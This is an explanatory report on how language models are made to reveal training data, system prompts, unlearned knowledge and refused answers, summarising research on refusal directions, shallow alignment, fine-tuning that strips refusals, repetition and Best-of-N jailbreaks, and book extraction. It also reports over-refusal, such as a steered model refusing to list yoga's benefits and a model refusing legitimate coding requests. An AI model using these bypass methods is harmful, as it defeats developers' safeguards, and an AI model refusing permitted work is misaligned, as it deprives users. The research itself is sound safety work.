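# Recovering What Language Models Are Trained to Withhold: Training Data, System Prompts, Unlearned Knowledge and Refused Answers

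## What is hidden in each of the four attacks, and where is it stored?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Four kinds of attack try to obtain some of the text that developers usually want a model to withhold. Training-data extraction makes a model reproduce passages from the text it learned from. System prompt extraction makes it reveal the private instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Attacks on unlearning bring back knowledge that developers tried to remove, and jailbreaks obtain answers to requests that developers trained the model to refuse. All four are forms of elicitation, which means any method of getting a model to produce output it does not give by default.

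Security researchers tend to put the four attacks in different categories. Wang, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*, sort attacks by what the attacker wants, so stealing training data or prompts counts as a breach of privacy and jailbreaking counts as misuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses similar categories in its catalogue of attacks, but observes that many techniques for getting past refusals also work for extracting information. It is therefore unclear whether the four are one problem or several, and whether a defense, a test, or a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a trained model, would carry over from one to the others. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*,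 caution that although a jailbreak can help an attacker extract a prompt, success at one does not establish success at the other.

### How a language model is built and run

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of a neural network acts on the next. They start out random. In pretraining, developers feed the model a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Grammar, facts and habits of style end up spread across the weights in a form that nobody can simply read off. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is not a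 database, so there is no entry to find and delete. Some passages are memorized, meaning they are stored closely enough that the model can reproduce them or an outsider can infer their presence.

Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 95% and "Lyon" a fraction of 1%. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training a model not to give an answer therefore means making the answer's tokens improbable, but an attacker can look for other text that makes them probable again.

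Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and is often followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. Refusal training is the part of this later training that makes the model decline certain requests. Unlearning, which usually comes after that, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or learned certain knowledge.

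The weights normally stay fixed while people chat with the model, but the contents of the context window change. This window is the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's instructions, which users usually do not see. The application then adds the conversation so far, the user's latest message, and perhaps documents or search results. The model receives everything as one run of tokens, and NIST traces many security holes to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

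### The four attacks side by side

In an extraction attack, a user gets a model to reproduce text from its training data. For example, if that data included a cookery blog, the user might type the first line of a recipe and the model might continue with the rest of it word for word.

Suppose a shop runs an assistant whose system prompt includes an instruction to recommend the house brand first. A customer who gets the assistant to print that instruction has carried out a system prompt extraction.

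*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) illustrates unlearning with a harmless fact, that Paris is the capital of France. A model edited to forget this might fail the direct question but still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital, and it is not obvious whether that should count as remembering.

A jailbreak could be innocent. For example, if a tutoring model refuses to give final answers to homework sums, a pupil could rewrite a sum as part of a story, and the model would give the answer when it completes the story.

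| Attack | What is hidden | Where it sits | What hides it | Who wants it hidden | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | Specific passages from the training text | Weights | Fine-tuning that favors assistant-style replies; sometimes filters | People named in the data, copyright holders, the developer | The output matches a real training passage, exactly or nearly |
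| System prompt extraction | The developer's instructions | Context window | An instruction to keep them secret, and a trained habit of obeying it; sometimes filters | The company that wrote them | The output repeats the prompt, nearly repeats it, or gives its meaning |
| Attacks on unlearning | Facts, records or skills | Weights, unless the deletion worked | The unlearning procedure | People using a right to erasure, copyright holders, developers worried about hazardous knowledge | The model again answers questions that it failed after unlearning |
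| Jailbreak | Answers to certain requests | Weights, as general ability | Refusal training; often filters as well | The developer, often for the sake of public safety | The model gives a real answer where it would have refused |

The system prompt is the only one of the four that the model never learned. Its text is supplied with each request and does not change the weights, so unlearning has nothing to remove. The developer cannot take it out of the context either, because the model needs the instructions there to follow them. Training can hide a system prompt only by teaching the model not to repeat it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that when two instructions conflict, its models should follow the one with higher authority. By that rule, a developer's request to keep the prompt secret should override a user's request to see it, though OpenAI is describing conflicts in general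 and does not discuss secrecy.

Not every developer wants to keep its system prompts secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes system prompts in its documentation. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, followed by third-party and possibly leaked material about its products. An extracted prompt may therefore be a trade secret or already public.

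A memorized passage also differs from a refused answer in that it existed before the attack, so a researcher with the training data can check the output against it. A refused answer may not exist anywhere until the model writes it, so a person or another model has to judge whether the reply delivers what the request asked for. Unlearning falls between these cases. *REBEL* (2026), a method for testing unlearned models, scores each reply from about 0 if it reveals nothing of the reference answer to about 1 if it reveals the answer.

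Papers on all four attacks often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets for which the attack meets a stated criterion. The criteria differ so much between attacks that their success rates can't be compared.

They can also miss leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) placed several numbers of equal length in a model's context and told the model to protect one of them. The model did not state the protected number, so a test that only looks for the secret in the reply would have found no leak. But avoiding the number distorted the rest of the output. A decoder that guesses numbers from this output recovered the protected one far above chance and the others only at chance. More forceful instructions made the protected number easier to recover, although the effect of wording varied between models.

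### Absent, deleted, suppressed or filtered

A model that replies "I don't know" may be in any of four conditions, and the literature often runs them together.

The knowledge may be absent because the model never learned it. For example, TOFU, a standard benchmark for unlearning, uses facts about invented writers. No attack can recover these facts from a model that was not trained on them.

The knowledge may also have been in the model once and then been removed. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this case. Their definition starts with a training set *D* and a forget set *F*, the part of *D* whose effect should be removed. The rest of *D* is the retain set. Because training involves chance, the same procedure can produce different models, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as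 models trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a stated tolerance. Both definitions use retrained models as the standard, but retraining the largest models often costs too much.

Even true deletion does not guarantee that a model will never produce the deleted information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every record containing a phone number and retrains the model. The new model may still produce that number because it has learned from other records what phone numbers look like.

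The third condition is suppression, in which the model could still produce the output, but training, instructions or editing have steered it away. Refusal training works this way, and so do most methods called unlearning in generative AI, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Some of these methods lower the probability of the unwanted answers. Others scramble the model's internal activations on the targeted topic or train it to say that it does not know. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, treats suppression as the pragmatic choice because real removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters and is hard to guarantee even then.

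Finally, a separate program between the model and the user may block certain inputs or outputs without changing the model. The model and the system around it are easy to confuse because people use one name for both, but ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 was one model inside it. The filter also needs some knowledge of what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to be able to recognize Spiderman to block pictures of him.

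The four can look identical from a model's replies alone. A common score for unlearning measures how much a reply overlaps with the correct answer, so a model that refuses every question gets a nearly perfect result. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the model's internal activations for a question about a named subject with those for the same question with the identity removed. The differences between the two should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The paper tests ten models on 96 questions about Harry Potter, whom all the models had seen in training, and 100 about the invented TOFU authors, on whom every model scored 0%. On a scale of scatter from 0 to 1, the invented authors scored higher than Harry Potter in all ten models, by an average of 0.69.

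That gap is wide, but it is somewhat inflated because it was measured at whichever layer of each network separated the groups best. It also comes from the easiest comparison, between facts a model knows and facts it never learned. Distinguishing deleted facts from suppressed ones is harder, because nobody has a large model that provably lacks a given fact. Building one would require training from scratch on data that provably excludes the fact, which Peleg and colleagues call prohibitively expensive.

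Researchers also disagree about where suppression ends and erasure begins. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. It therefore classes two well-known unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, as erasure, while accepting that light fine-tuning can restore some of what they removed. Yoon and colleagues class the same two methods as obfuscation and suppression, because neither guarantees a match with a retrained model.

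The first criterion is weak because its result depends on how hard someone has looked for the right prompt. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), a Llama-3-8B model answered 27% of the targeted biology questions correctly after unlearning with OrthoGrad. Two attacks that used only text left accuracy at about 25%. A third, GCG, which uses the model's own weights to search for an effective input, raised it to 62%. GCG doesn't change the weights, so by the first criterion the knowledge was concealed all along, though a tester with only text access would have concluded it was erased. Attacks that use the weights are not always stronger. A Zephyr-7B model unlearned with another method, ELM, went from 27% to 49% under GCG and to 54% under Crescendo, which needs only a conversation of several turns.

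### What the attacker can reach

Anyone who claims that something is hidden should therefore state from whom. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines behavioral suppression as holding against people who can only query the model under standard conditions, whereas true forgetting would hold against everyone, including people with the weights. Four levels of access matter in practice.

An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the model's text replies, as an ordinary user does. This still allows adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on previous replies or designs it to defeat a particular defense.

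Some services also return token probabilities, which, unlike the text alone, show how close the model came to writing something else. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses them to infer a hidden prompt. The attack works even if the service reports only the probability of the most likely token, as long as users can raise or lower the probabilities of chosen tokens. The increase needed to make a token the most likely one shows how far behind it was.

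A fine-tuning service lets a customer change a model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a version of the model on them. NIST warns that this can remove refusals and raise the risk of training-data extraction.

When a developer releases a model for download, attackers get full access to its weights, which is called white-box access. They can then read the model's internal activations, retrain it and run it without any external filters.

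The usual labels don't clearly separate the levels of access in the middle of this range. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses "gray-box" for attacks that rely on partial signals such as token probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include the ability to fine-tune in their definition of white-box access, and NIST groups fine-tuning services with downloadable weights under "model control". Charnock and colleagues write about outside evaluators, who often get only text access. For a model with downloadable weights, a text-only test covers much less than an attacker can do.

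Access to a model's weights helps more with some of the four attacks than with others. The weights contain memorized text, unlearned knowledge and refused answers, or the ability to produce them. A company's system prompt is not in the weights, so downloading the same model does not reveal it. An attacker can still use the downloaded model to develop queries. Nayan and colleagues describe an attack called PLeak, which searches for effective queries on stand-in models and then sends them to the real target.

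## How does refusal training hide an answer without deleting it?

Refusal training teaches a model to favor a refusal over an answer when it should decline a request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to give a higher numerical reward to the replies they prefer. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward.

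### What the training objective rewards

RLHF also penalizes a model for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its goal as maximizing

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ q)

Here q is the model before this stage and p is the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible solution has a simple form. For a request x and a reply y with reward r(x, y),

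p(y | x) = q(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

Suppose a model would answer a request 90% of the time and refuse 10% of the time, and that the factor for refusing is 1,100 times the factor for answering. The odds change from 9 to 1 in favor of answering to about 122 to 1 against, so the model now answers less than 1% of the time. That probability can't reach zero while rewards are finite. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities also stays the same, so a model that was ten times more likely to give the correct answer than some wrong one still will be when it does answer. The formula shows that a model can fully meet the training objective with its knowledge intact. It doesn't prove that the knowledge always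 survives, because real training only approximates this solution and a reward might penalize correct answers more than wrong ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. For a request x with a preferred refusal R and a rejected answer A, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ( β log[p(R | x) / q(R | x)] − β log[p(A | x) / q(A | x)] )

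averaged over all the pairs. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity inside it is a margin, which grows as training favors the refusal over the answer. At the start p equals q, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update pushes the margin wider, and the push from a given pair has a weight that starts at one half and drops below 1% once that pair's margin reaches 5.

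This loss depends only on the probabilities of the two replies. A model could reduce it by forgetting the answer, but learning to refuse works just as well. The loss doesn't guarantee more refusals, because it measures only how probable the two replies are relative to each other. In an example from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), most pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO made both the preferred and the rejected refusals less likely, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

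In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, produce less toxic text, then examined what had changed inside it. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights had barely changed, and the components that promote toxic words were still there. Small changes spread over many layers had shifted the model's activations so that they triggered those components less. When the researchers made just seven of the components easier to trigger, toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse than before. Swearing is simpler than refusing, however. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which covers four models, also finds that a few toxic neurons don't fully explain the effect.

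*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's warning that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. To account for knowledge hidden this way, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its capability tests, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability.

### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

If the model still contains the answer, an attacker needs a prompt that makes it probable again. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why such prompts exist.

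Refusal training can fail because of competing objectives. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, an attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation.

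The other is mismatched generalization, in which safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining did. A model may have learned from web pages how to read an encoding but never been trained to refuse requests written in it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with none. Requiring the reply to open agreeably raised GPT-4's rate to 22%, while requiring a neutral greeting instead raised it to only 6%, which supports the first explanation. Encoding the request and the reply worked on GPT-4 34% of the time, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded text. The best combination of techniques got GPT-4 to comply 94% of the time. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic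 had trained it against them, but some other attack worked for each of the 32 requests.

The paper argues that making models larger will not by itself solve either problem. The conflict between goals comes from the training objective, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training may have missed. Those 2023 models are long out of date, but later papers report similar gaps elsewhere. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that combined attacks can succeed even when a model has defenses against each one. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) finds that refusals in ordinary conversation often don't carry over to prompts that involve software tools. Its tool prompts were also worded differently, so the tools may not be the cause.

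### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in a model's activations, the long list of numbers the model carries from layer to layer for every token. Each layer adds to this list, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change in it. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. They repeated this at every layer and at each position between the user's text and the reply, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on separate examples.

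"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 chat models with downloadable weights, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the chosen direction from the models' internal activations made them answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous. A weight edit equivalent to erasing the direction raised Qwen 7B's compliance on 159 harmful requests from 7% to 79%. Llama-2 7B's compliance rose from 0% to 23% with its usual system prompt and reached 80% without it. General ability hardly changed. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before the edit. The edit used no examples of harmful answers, so the models can't have learned what to say from it.

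Arditi and colleagues presented this as proof that such a direction exists, and left open whether it represents refusal or something like danger. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found independent directions, where erasing one barely changes how strongly another appears. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together worked better than erasing the single averaged direction.

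Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing details. The activation directions for these kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but pushing activations along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. After the safety direction was erased, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. One direction can therefore control refusal without being the whole mechanism.

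Two 2026 results are harder to reconcile with a single refusal direction. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that erasing the direction lowered refusals in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but raised them in Qwen and Gemma. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found no single direction, layer or attention head that accounts for refusal in the models it tested. Only supplying the start of the reply produced coherent compliance. A single direction thus seems to be a weakness of some models rather than a necessary result of refusal training.

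There is more agreement that refusal is added late in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced its development in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. The model's representation of moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, but the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. Erasing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but changed the model's score on moral judgments by only two points.

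### The first few tokens

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training can therefore make an answer a thousand times less likely by making its first token a thousand times less likely, while leaving the probabilities of the later tokens unchanged.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on harmful answers. The probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow alignment. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which has no refusal training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to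 2.1%. When they gave the chat models the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to more than 50%.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies rarely write ones that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself produces, so a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

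Developers can train against this. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal, which often improved resistance to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of preference training that suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong.

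Models can also still detect harm after they stop refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The activations at those tokens clearly separate harmful from harmless text, and the signal gets stronger as the reply gets longer. The refusal behavior is shallow even though the model can detect harm deep into an answer it continues to write.

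### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmful answers removes refusals quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. In the main experiment, refusals weakened in all 21 versions trained on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. Training on math problems or medical questions mostly did not weaken refusals.

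To test whether the fine-tuned models had stopped recognizing harmful requests or still recognized them and answered anyway, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads harmfulness from the activations, to each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the reply, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. Some loss at that position is normal, because a probe for request length also got worse there, but the loss for harmfulness followed the rise in compliance much more closely.

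A probe shows what information researchers can read from the activations, but the model may not use that information. Still, the result suggests why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. The training examples contain answers and no refusals, so training on them makes helpful openings more likely, and nothing in the loss preserves the link between recognizing harm and refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output, and that this explains why refusals are both easy to lose and easy to restore.

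Other explanations could also be true. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several, including that refusals depend on a small share of the weights and that the volume of pretraining data makes the model tend to revert to its earlier behavior. The choice of training examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains models to answer harmless requests they had wrongly refused, and studies when this also makes them answer harmful ones.

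### How well refusals hold in late 2026

Refusals have become much harder to get around, at least in OpenAI's own tests. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques and reports that the improvement extends to longer interactions.

Outside testers have also found progress, with some gaps remaining. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both Claude models with four families of automated attacks and 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models vote on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises of the kind that worked on GPT-4 in 2023 almost never succeeded, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

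Results for a finished product do not measure refusal training alone. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, but *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* explains that Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. Anthropic also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests.

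More reliable refusals can also make a model less useful. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more requests that it should have accepted.

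## How is memorized training text drawn out of a chat model?

A chat model that never recites its training data may have memorized very little of it, or it may have learned to reply like an assistant instead of reciting. Researchers have developed tests and attacks to find out which.

### Discoverable and extractable memorization

A passage is discoverably memorized if the model completes it correctly when given the text that precedes it in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of training data that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The model has memorized that line if its most likely continuation of the first four words is the number. This test requires a copy of the training text, which developers have but attackers usually don't.

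*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines extractable memorization: a training passage is extractable if someone with no access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for extractable memorization. The model must assign the passage a higher probability than comparable text it was not trained on, and a realistic number of attempts must be enough to obtain the passage. The paper tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on *The Da Vinci Code*, prompting it with the 50 tokens before each passage. With a newer novel by the same author as the comparison text, the paper found that the model had memorized 68.5% of the book. However, a user making 100,000 attempts per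 passage could reliably obtain only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least probable passages that still counted as memorized would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts each.

### Which passages a model memorizes

According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the best-supported finding in this research is that repeating a text in the training data makes a model more likely to memorize it. Larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions.

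Carlini and colleagues measured both effects, along with the effect of context length, on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the opening of sequences from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. All three relationships were roughly log-linear. For model size, this means

share completed ≈ a + 19 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

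in percentage points, where a is a constant. A model ten times larger therefore completed 19 points more of the sequences. The models rarely completed sequences that appeared only a few times in training, but did much better on those that appeared hundreds of times. The largest model completed 33% of sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

Those shares are high because the researchers oversampled repeated text. They estimate that the largest model memorized at least 1% of its training data overall. To check that bigger models were not just better at guessing, they gave the same sequences to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

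Removing duplicates from the training data therefore helps, but models still memorize some text that appears only a few times. Carlini and colleagues consider differential privacy a poor remedy for heavily repeated text because it limits only the influence of a single record. Later work on individual facts, as opposed to exact passages, also links memorization to model size. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the number of facts a model memorizes grows linearly with its size.

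Some memorized passages appear only when the prompt contains a long stretch of the text leading up to them, so an audit that uses short prompts will miss them. The need for this context also protects the passages from attackers who don't have the preceding text.

### Why ChatGPT looked private

An early extraction attack on GPT-2 confirmed only about 600 memorized passages, although tests that prompted models with the openings of training passages suggested that many had memorized around 1% of their training data. The GPT-2 team had checked its results by hand with web searches, and Nasr and colleagues found that the difficulty of checking explained most of the gap. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. They then used a program to search the training data for matching runs of at least 50 tokens, the usual minimum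 in the field. Each model yielded between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token passages.

The same prompts extracted almost no training text from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, which appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model. It might have memorized less, or its chat training might have been hiding what it had memorized. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* points out that the second explanation was plausible because OpenAI had described training GPT-4 not to emit training data. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), also compared GPT-3.5-turbo with a sister model that follows instructions but has no conversational training, and found that the sister model copied about 40 times as much training text.

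To get past the chat training, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo an endless repetitive task. The model did the task correctly for a while, then stopped behaving like a chatbot and began to produce unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some matched the training data word for word. The model produced training data 150 times as often as under earlier attacks, and the researchers recovered over 10,000 examples for about $200. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers counted only exact matches with nine terabytes of public text, and the true number was probably higher. An automatic search found phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs.

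The attack's success depended heavily on the model. Open models also stopped doing the task but almost never produced memorized text, and the attack did not work on GPT-4. Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped doing the task in 44% of 3,750 replies, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those replies came from identifiable training text. OpenAI has since blocked the original attack. The researchers still don't know why the repetition worked.

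### Extraction by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning worked on more models. In the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues trained chat models on 1,000 examples of text completion, so that they would continue a passage as a base model does. They used two sets of examples, one of ordinary documents and one of passages that the repetition attack had recovered. They then prompted the models with Wikipedia snippets again and ignored any output that repeated the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the share of output tokens that belonged to memorized passages.

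| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on ordinary documents | After training on recovered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. Fine-tuning on ordinary documents was enough to undo much of the protection, just as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. LLaMA2-Chat yielded far less memorized text than the others, but the same model without chat training copied 4.11% of its tokens. The fine-tuned chat model therefore probably still contained memorized text that the attack did not extract.

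Fine-tuning also let the researchers target particular documents. When they gave the fine-tuned model the beginning of a passage they knew GPT-3.5 had memorized, it reproduced the next 50 tokens more than 75% of the time. For excerpts from published books, the figure was 4%, though some of those books may not have been in the training data. Nasr and colleagues expect this attack to be harder to block than the repetition attack unless companies make large changes to their fine-tuning services.

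*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also led GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to recite copyrighted books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes the paper's main measurements but accepts that fine-tuning can reveal what a model had already memorized.

### Whole books from open-weight models

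A model can memorize scattered passages without memorizing any complete work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They picked half of the books at random. About every ten characters in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and multiplied the probabilities of the next 50 to get p, the chance that it would produce them all exactly. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the Llama models' training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

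Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, though an average would not have shown this. It had memorized about 0.6% of passages across Books3, but memorized passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta, they covered less than 0.4%.

Longer prompts could raise coverage considerably. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. Memorization also varied by developer. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% to 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba, although it is unclear whether those models were trained on the whole book.

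The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so the researchers supplied the chapter headings. They also had full control over how the software chose each token, which users of commercial chat services do not have. They used the base model, so there was no chat training to overcome.

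### Books from four commercial models

In two US copyright rulings in 2025, judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether commercial systems could do so. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, using only text prompts and replies.

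In the first of two phases, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening and asked it to continue word for word. They moved on to the second phase if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the rest of that opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which randomly changes the wording and spelling of a request until one version works. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts.

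In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused or signaled the end of the book, or when they reached the limit on requests. Some runs took hundreds of requests.

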